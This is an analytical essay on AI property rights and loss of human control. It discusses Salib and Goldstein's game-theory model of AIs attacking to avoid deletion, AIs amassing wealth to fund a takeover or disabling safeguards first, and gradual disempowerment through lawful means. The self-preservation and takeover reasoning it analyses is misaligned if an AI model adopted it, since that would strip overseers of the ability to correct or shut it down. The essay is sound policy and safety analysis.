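One of Hanson's readers pointed out that engineers able to make robots obey the law could presumably give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* adds that an AI that wanted people to get what they want would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could accept both points and still doubt that anyone will manage to build such an AI. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that even trying to prove that AIs and all their successors will stay benign would take very strict controls. He would rather have each generation pay the next, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

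### Why both sides might strike first

Current law doesn't give AIs this kind of stake. A company that owns a model may copy, retrain or delete it, and keeps whatever the model earns. Salib said in episode 44 of the AXRP podcast (2025) that this arrangement probably makes a catastrophe more likely. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, uses a game-theory model to explain why.

One game-theoretic model assumes an AI that is roughly as capable as a human, has some goals of its own and can anticipate what people will do. Its owner wants to replace it, because a system that shares 40 percent of the owner's goals is worth less than one that shares 80 percent. The AI has reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals after being deleted or retrained. The police and the government would take the owner's side. In the game, humans and the AI can each attack, permanently disabling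 the other, or leave the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, as with the two AIs that had to choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

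This result depends on the large reward for attacking a peaceful opponent. If that reward were 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack an opponent it trusted, and peace could last without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, but they chose these partly because this case is the hardest to resolve.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects its owner to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would work. In their model, such a right lets humans go on exploiting the AI but moves 1,500 of the 5,000 to it. The AI then prefers obeying, which gives it 1,500, to fighting, which gives it 1,000. But small changes in the numbers upset this balance. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more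 than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, leaving themselves less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but then the AI would do best to attack. AIs might also expect humans to withdraw a right that humans gain nothing by granting.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts because both sides can gain from them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the loser would have no court left to sue in. But a court could enforce a small exchange, such as some computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can repeat it until one of them attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. Contracts would be of little use to an AI that could not keep its earnings or sue people who damaged it, so Salib and Goldstein would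 also give AIs two other rights that companies already have, to own property and to claim compensation for harm.

The 1,667 exchanges assume that distant payoffs are worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only of a very patient AI. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per exchange, endless trade is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000 however long it lasts, and the AI attacks. An AI that values next year's payoffs at a little over 80 percent of this year's is patient enough if the two sides trade every day, but almost no AI would be patient enough if they traded once a year.

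Trade also leaves a second stable outcome in which both sides attack, because nobody wants to be the only one holding back. Suppose trade is worth $V$ in total, and one side thinks the other will trade with probability $q$ and otherwise attack at once. Trading is better than attacking when

$$qV > 5{,}000q + 1{,}000(1-q), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{1{,}000}{V - 4{,}000}.$$

With 1,667 exchanges, each side would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the other would cooperate. The required confidence falls to 50 percent with 2,000 exchanges and to 17 percent with about 3,300. Salib and Goldstein think trade would be so valuable that both sides would choose it, and that granting AIs rights would itself show them that humans meant to cooperate.

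Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has made people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between them. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could not replace each other with machines, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human work has nothing to offer an AI. They think whether human work keeps its value depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would want the energy that keeps people alive, but one short of chips might hire people, who can live without chips.

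Trade must also have no foreseeable end. If an AI could predict when human work would stop being worth buying, it would plan to attack by then, and humans who expected this would have reason to attack first.

### Owners with nothing to sell

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* tries to make its argument without relying on human labour staying valuable. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He would let AIs with lasting goals refuse work, earn wages and own anything a person can own. Like Hanson, he is content for humans to live entirely on income from land and shares. He expects AIs to leave this property alone because taking it would make every other owner fear losing theirs next.

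In AXRP's episode *48*, Assadi argues that the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars, because people elsewhere would then fear for their own property and would work and invest less. The states could amend the constitution to make the seizure legal, and Alaska could not defeat them in a war. He points to the Bolsheviks, who confiscated nearly all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output then fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Confiscation does not account for all of these losses, because there was also a civil war. The Bolsheviks stayed in power for seven decades despite the collapse, though Stalin later had many of their early leaders killed.

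Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that Alaskans do useful work, whereas the humans in Assadi's future do none. AIs could therefore agree to rob only those who do no useful work, and everyone else would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that every AI will become useless when better ones arrive, and will then want to live on its savings. Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might depend on weaker AIs that did, and the weaker ones could refuse to work for the same pay after seeing what had happened to humans.

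A small calculation shows when this fear would be enough. Suppose humans own a share $h$ of all wealth and produce nothing. If AIs take it, the disruption destroys a fraction $L$ of everything, and each AI then has a probability $p$ of losing its own wealth in a later seizure. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth prefers to keep the law when

$$1 - h \ge (1-p)(1-L).$$

If humans own 1 percent of all wealth and seizing it causes no disruption, a 1 percent risk that the AIs' own property will be seized next is enough to deter them. If humans own 90 percent, the risk has to be 90 percent, and still 87.5 percent even if the disruption destroys a fifth of all wealth.

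Assadi's argument therefore offers much more reassurance to humans who own little than to humans who own a lot. Early on, when people own nearly everything, they might instead be safe for the reason Salib and Goldstein give, which is that AIs would still need human work. The dangerous period would come if human work lost its value while humans still owned most of the world. People who live on income from land and shares could be in that position.

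### The line between humans and AIs

The probability $p$ also depends on where AIs think a seizure would stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that an obvious dividing line makes robbery safer for the robbers, because everyone can treat it as a special case. Slaveholders in the American South had secure property and credit among themselves for generations, while the law barred the people they enslaved from owning anything. They did not fear the precedent because they did not expect anyone to enslave them. Assadi could answer that an AI has better reason to expect to become obsolete than a slaveholder had to expect to become a slave.

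That answer is weaker if AIs can avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading themselves. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan suggested that AIs would be easier to upgrade, since their makers know what data they learned from and can inspect their workings more easily than a brain's. Designers can also plan an AI with later improvements in mind, which nobody can do for people who are already alive.

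People do not respect the property of animals. Assadi thinks this is because animals cannot understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. An AI might cooperate in ways that humans could never follow, but he compares this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream, because both belong to the same system of property.

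Filan then argued that, by Assadi's reasoning, people who expect AI to surpass them should avoid killing pigs, so as not to set a bad example. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them. But Filan believes that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about this a great deal. This is some evidence that even thoughtful agents do not worry much about precedents set across a line as clear as the one between species.

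*Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring the line between humans and AIs, with many kinds of AIs and human-machine hybrids, and friendships and trade between them. It warns especially against applying different laws to the two groups or separating them like foreign nations. Some of Salib and Goldstein's proposals would sharpen the line by denying AIs the rights to privacy, to reproduce and to improve themselves, and Goldstein has suggested giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. These measures might make an AI less dangerous, but they would make it easier for AIs to see humans as a separate group they could rob without setting a precedent.

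### Wealth that could pay for a takeover

The right to earn money and own property could also help a misaligned AI prepare an attack. It could trade peacefully for years, spend its profits on computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it no longer needed anyone.

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the danger that AIs with property rights could use their earnings against humans, but they think rights would usually reduce it. They believe a very weak AI could not do much harm with its earnings, and the loss of trade would not deter a very strong one. They argue that an AI between these extremes would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst, rights would delay a war. They concede that the delay could make humans certain to lose a war they might have won earlier.

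Their conclusion depends heavily on war being nearly certain without rights. Suppose humans have an even chance of winning a war now and no chance later. If war is certain without rights, granting them reduces the risk of defeat as long as the chance of a later war is below 50 percent. But if companies would probably manage to switch the AI off, the chance of war without rights might be only 20 percent. The risk of defeat would then be 10 percent, and granting rights would reduce it only if the chance of a later war were below 10 percent.

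To keep that chance low, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving their own abilities without human oversight, and require them to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of themselves. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. Because an offence might not have done any damage yet, fines would have to reflect how much closer it brought the AI to being impossible to govern. The rules would be hard to enforce, however, because an AI could pay people to buy what it was not allowed to own.

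They also suggest making an attack more harmful to the AIs themselves, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production after a takeover. Most human computing uses simpler hardware, so people would lose less from this than AIs would. But an AI would have a strong reason to disable such a system before it attacked, and a false alarm could do great damage.

### Whether humans would keep the bargain

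Humans, rather than AIs, might break the law once AIs had something worth taking. Salib and Goldstein note that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his debts to them came due. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich Jewish merchants to extort their wealth, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because it was hard to collect debts from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

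The Portuguese case supports Assadi's claim that seizures frighten other traders, but it shows why that fear may not prevent further seizures. The Inquisition kept what it took and used the money to find more victims, while the country's merchants bore much of the cost. A government short of money might treat rich AIs the same way, even if this made its citizens poorer in the long run.

Governments could also tax AIs so heavily that their rights became worthless, and AIs without votes could do little about it. Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote either, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trade. This argument is strongest for owners who can take their business elsewhere, as some AIs might be able to.

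Salib and Goldstein's views on timing make the promise less secure. They would rather grant rights too early than too late. Critics object that society might then be unable to take the rights back, but they reply that people would unite to do so after a serious attack by AIs. They may well be right, but a peaceful AI could then lose its rights because of what another AI had done. That risk gives it more reason to act before people turn against AIs in general, which is another form of the commitment problem.

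### Bargains with today's models

Under existing law, an AI cannot enforce a deal with its owner. A company might offer a model some computing time in return for admitting that its goals differ from the company's, but the model could not sue if the company broke the deal and deleted it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that rights would give AIs less reason to deceive people, but Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

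Assadi told AXRP that giving rights to a current system like Claude Opus 4.5 would make no sense, because an AI should first have goals that persist from one situation to another. Without such goals, a model would have little use for savings, and the threat of losing them would not influence it much.

Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could demand wages, and wondered whether the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development. Assadi mainly answered that companies would train AIs to voluntarily hand over their wages, which he thought Anthropic could easily do with Claude. Filan suspected that this would become harder once models could work coherently for months, but he declined to make a firm prediction. Assadi's alternative was that the law could give the maker a limited share of what the AI earned.

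Assadi thinks this would give companies a better reason to solve alignment than the fear of revolt does. He repeats a comparison between slavery and tiger farming, which may profit the farmer but also endangers the neighbours. A company that keeps AIs as property likewise bears only part of the risk that they will revolt, but it would bear the whole loss if an AI kept its wages. However, an AI that handed over its wages might do so only until it was strong enough to stop. Assadi agrees that if companies could be sure of its motives, people would need the protection of property law much less. He wants that protection mainly for later, because he expects AIs' values to drift as they build and copy their successors.

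## Human loss of control by lawful means

Assadi and Hanson hope that humans can live comfortably as owners in an economy that AIs run. Others doubt that the owners would stay in charge of such an economy. They argue that people could lose control even if nobody robbed them, courts enforced every contract, and every AI did what its owner asked. Such a loss would not count as an AI takeover and requires neither misaligned AI nor a decisive strategic advantage, so proving that seizure would be impossible or unprofitable does not rule it out.

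### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. In its account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can treat them too badly for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

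AI would first make the economy less dependent on human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. People spend what they earn, which gives firms a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work, consumers no longer receive most of that money as wages. Workers and firms may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to acquire, which would speed up the change.

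AI would replace human judgement next. An AI that drafts contracts cheaply may eventually be better than people at deciding which ones to sign. A company that insisted on human approval would then be slower than its rivals, for the reason Gwern gave, and would lose business to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the AIs' work to be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely.

Governments face similar pressure from rival states. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, but one funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to. The paper compares this to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can use discretion in applying a harsh law, but automated weapons and government offices would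 remove both restraints.

Using one institution to repair another can move the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. Culture may not be a reliable check either. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living believers, which limited the damage they could do, but AIs could spread one without living believers.

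This account of how incentives would change is persuasive, but it may underestimate how long institutions can outlast the incentives that created them. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil. Neither case is a full test, since most workers expect to be pensioners one day and Norway still needs Norwegians to run it.

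*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that the gradual accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. But chip factories and data centres currently depend on well-run states and firms. If these institutions decayed early, AI progress might stall before people became dispensable.

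### Concentrated wealth and weakened democracy

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes a scenario in which there may be no AI-driven boom. Carvalho calls this scenario a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome. In it, the people who control AI companies gain power, so his worry is about some humans ruling others.

In Carvalho's scenario, a government that badly wants growth and fears falling behind China exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helps finance them, and protects their models from theft. State and industry merge into an "AI complex". With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies buy up their suppliers and customers, forming an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the world economy.

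They can also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost it 100 a year with an AI service priced at 20. Once the staff have gone, a sole supplier can raise its price to 100 before rehiring becomes worthwhile, or higher if rehiring is expensive. The firm's whole saving then goes to the supplier. If several suppliers offer equally good services, competition keeps the price near 20.

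Carvalho recognises that much depends on this. He thought cheap, widely available AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and that such AI would greatly reduce the danger of a black hole. But governments might still restrict competition for security reasons, and the companies that build products on AI models could become dominant instead.

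Economic power would then weaken democracy. If AI put many people out of work, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. The government would have to bargain with the AI companies for money, which would give them a say in how it was spent. The companies could also punish opponents by denying them access to the best models.

Carvalho's other political argument doesn't require a few companies to dominate. European elites accepted democracy partly because they feared unrest and strikes, and they supported public education because they needed skilled workers. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, but an owner with capable robots might need nobody. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government loses the taxes it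 used to collect on both.

That example overstates how far the family could escape taxation, because a government can tax land and machinery even when their owner sells nothing. Voters would also have years to pass such a tax while the rich still needed them. Carvalho has better evidence for his claim that AI can suppress protest, citing research which found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology reduces unrest.

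### The year AI-controlled capital passes half

A simple example shows how control could shift without anyone becoming poorer. Let humans start with 99 units of capital that grow by 5 percent a year, and let AIs control 1 unit that grows by 15 percent. "Control" here means that AIs own the capital or direct it without any human able to overrule them. The two amounts are equal when

$$99 \times 1.05^t = 1.15^t, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.15/1.05)} \approx 50.5.$$

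The AI share therefore passes half during the 51st year.

| Year | Human-owned capital | AI-controlled capital | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 25 | 335 | 33 | 9% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 1,084 | 49% |
| 75 | 3,844 | 35,673 | 90% |
| 100 | 13,019 | 1,174,313 | 99% |

When the AI and human shares are equal, people are nearly twelve times as rich as they were at the start. Halfway to that point, the AI share is only 9 percent, so people may feel little alarm while the trend is still easy to reverse.

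Wealth grows at roughly the rate of return it earns, minus the fractions spent and lost to taxes and theft. Saved wages add to it. Hanson's Quillette essay suggests that AIs' wealth might grow faster because they could be more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. Patience alone could account for the whole gap in the example. If everyone earned 15 percent, and people spent a tenth of their wealth each year while AIs spent nothing, people's wealth would grow by 5 percent a year and AIs' by 15 percent. If people spent only a hundredth, the AI share would take about 526 years to reach half.

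In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell applies similar reasoning to inequality among people. Once capital can fully replace labour, he expects almost everything to end up with those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and in particular with those who save most and invest for the highest long-run return. If the world became stable enough that no great shock redistributed wealth, he thinks only a steeply progressive global tax on capital or unprecedented philanthropy by the rich would prevent this. An AI that started with some wealth and saved everything would fit his description of the winners well.

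AIs might not get that wealth from wages. Hanson expects AI wages to stay near an AI's running costs because AIs would be so easy to copy. Agency rents could supply it instead. If AI managers keep 1 percent of people's wealth each year, and people's wealth still grows by 5 percent after paying them, the AI share passes half in the 26th year.

A gap of ten percentage points would probably not last for a century, since returns usually fall as capital becomes abundant. But with any lasting gap, AIs' wealth would eventually overtake people's. If people's wealth grew by 10 percent a year and AIs' by 15, this would take about 103 years.

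### Owners, shareholders, voters and customers

People could avoid the crossing by owning part of whatever grows fastest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument unconvincing because some humans will still own capital that brings in a large income even after wages disappear. If people in the example moved a tenth of their initial capital into investments that grew by 15 percent and reinvested all the returns, their share of total wealth would never fall below 90 percent.

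Most people, however, have little to move. Hanson divides the world into AIs, those who own AIs or the things AIs need (such as hardware, energy, patents and land), and everyone else. He expects that as AI improves, the first two groups will grow richer relative to the third, which contains almost everyone today. He suggests insurance that would pay out from a global portfolio of those assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. He prefers this to a basic income funded by local taxes, because the AI economy might be elsewhere. The insurance could keep people fed, but they or someone else would have to buy it before the jobs disappeared.

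Owners can also lose power while keeping their property. According to Kulveit and colleagues, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) cites the English landed aristocracy, which lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* instead predicts that AI will entrench existing powers. The two views are compatible if capital comes to matter more than labour but the most important kind of capital changes.

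Economists might answer that shareholders can dismiss a manager, human or AI, who works against their interests. This is a check on an AI that loses money or steals, but it is a weaker way to keep humans in charge. Most Americans own few if any shares directly, and institutional investors and proxy advisers, who may have different interests, hold much of the voting power (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Shareholders would also have to pay for human control. Suppose a company worth 1,000 earns 15 percent a year under an AI manager and 5 percent under a human. Choosing the human would cost the shareholders 100 a year, while most of the benefit of keeping humans in charge of the economy would go to people who own no shares in the company.

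Voters have an advantage over workers here, because a vote counts whether or not the voter is useful. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians may come to rely on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Elections would continue but have less effect on the law. Hanson responds to the similar fear of AI propaganda by arguing that people already listen to many competing persuaders and trust others to advise them on whom to believe. Politicians could likewise consult rival AIs, which would help unless the AIs all had the same bias or the same interest in the answer.

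Competition also gives people only limited protection. Firms that ignore their customers lose business, but only in proportion to what those customers spend. In the example, people would be about 130 times as rich after a century, so firms would still want to sell to them. But how much people can buy of anything in fixed supply depends on their share of all wealth. If the price of land rose in line with total wealth, they could afford only about a ninetieth as much land as at the start. Those who already owned land could keep it by never selling, unless a tax based on its value came to exceed their income, in which case they would lawfully lose it.

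### How far AI makes decisions

Heavy use of AI is not evidence that people have handed over control. An AI that writes a company's software is performing a task. But if it chooses which products to build or how much to spend on them, and nobody who can overrule it reviews the choice, it is making the company's decisions.

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that individual humans still guided most economic activity and had delegated only a small number of economic choices, to systems such as those that recommend products, trade shares or manage logistics. This was an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and it predates Codex and Claude Code, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a description of 2026. The evidence about governments is also limited. The facial-recognition systems that Carvalho discusses help officials identify protesters, but buying them does not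 mean that officials have stopped deciding whom to arrest.

More recent results from AI companies mostly concern what AI can do. Anthropic, for example, compared the quality of Claude's research decisions with that of human researchers' decisions. A company whose model did well on such a test could still leave every decision to its staff, though it would have less reason to.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed a test that comes closer to delegated decisions. In the description Carvalho quotes, an AI receives 100,000 dollars and has about three months to research a market, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and collect the revenue. In 2023 Suleyman thought it quite likely that an AI could do most of this on its own within five years. An AI that passed would make most of a small firm's decisions, although a person would still have decided to invest the money.

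To track the change directly, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. Counting human signatures would be misleading, because a loan officer who approves 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. How often she overrules the AI is not conclusive either, since she has little reason to object to good recommendations. An employer could learn more by inserting some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many she catches.

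### What Hanson's objection rules out

Hanson accepts much of this forecast, including the possibility that humans will no longer be "at the center of running our civilization", as he writes in Quillette. He doesn't predict that AIs will own most capital, but his argument doesn't rule it out, and their share would eventually pass half if their capital kept growing faster than humans' capital.

Hanson's objection therefore gives reasons to doubt that AIs will seize control suddenly and unlawfully, and to expect that people who own the right assets will not starve. It does not rule out a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith and many other researchers would count that loss as an existential catastrophe, whereas Hanson points out that AIs might have earned their positions under the same rules that now decide which humans run things.

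A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* similarly argues that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad, and that discomfort with it comes from loyalty to the human species. Most people might hardly notice the change, since few have much influence over an economy or a state today. Kulveit and colleagues reply that humanity would no longer be able to direct resources towards its own ends, which they consider an enormous loss even if living standards never fell.

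But influence also protects wealth, so people who lost their influence might lose their wealth too. An ordinary citizen is safe partly because her government needs millions of people like her. If it stopped needing them, her comfort would depend on rules that others write. Humans who owned little would be less tempting to rob, but AIs or their owners could still change the rules without taking anyone's property.

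In an interview with AXRP, Assadi says that hunter-gatherers generally expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, ostracise or even murder one who refuses. He takes this as evidence that property rights do not depend on human instinct, which makes it more plausible that AIs would respect them. It is also evidence that property rules vary with how a society produces what it needs, and an economy run by AIs would do that very differently.

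Giving up influence would be less risky if people could take it back. Carvalho doubts they would keep that ability, because people who compete with AI may invest less in learning and have fewer skilled humans to learn from. Shareholders could still vote to dismiss an AI manager, but they might not find a person who knew how to run the company.
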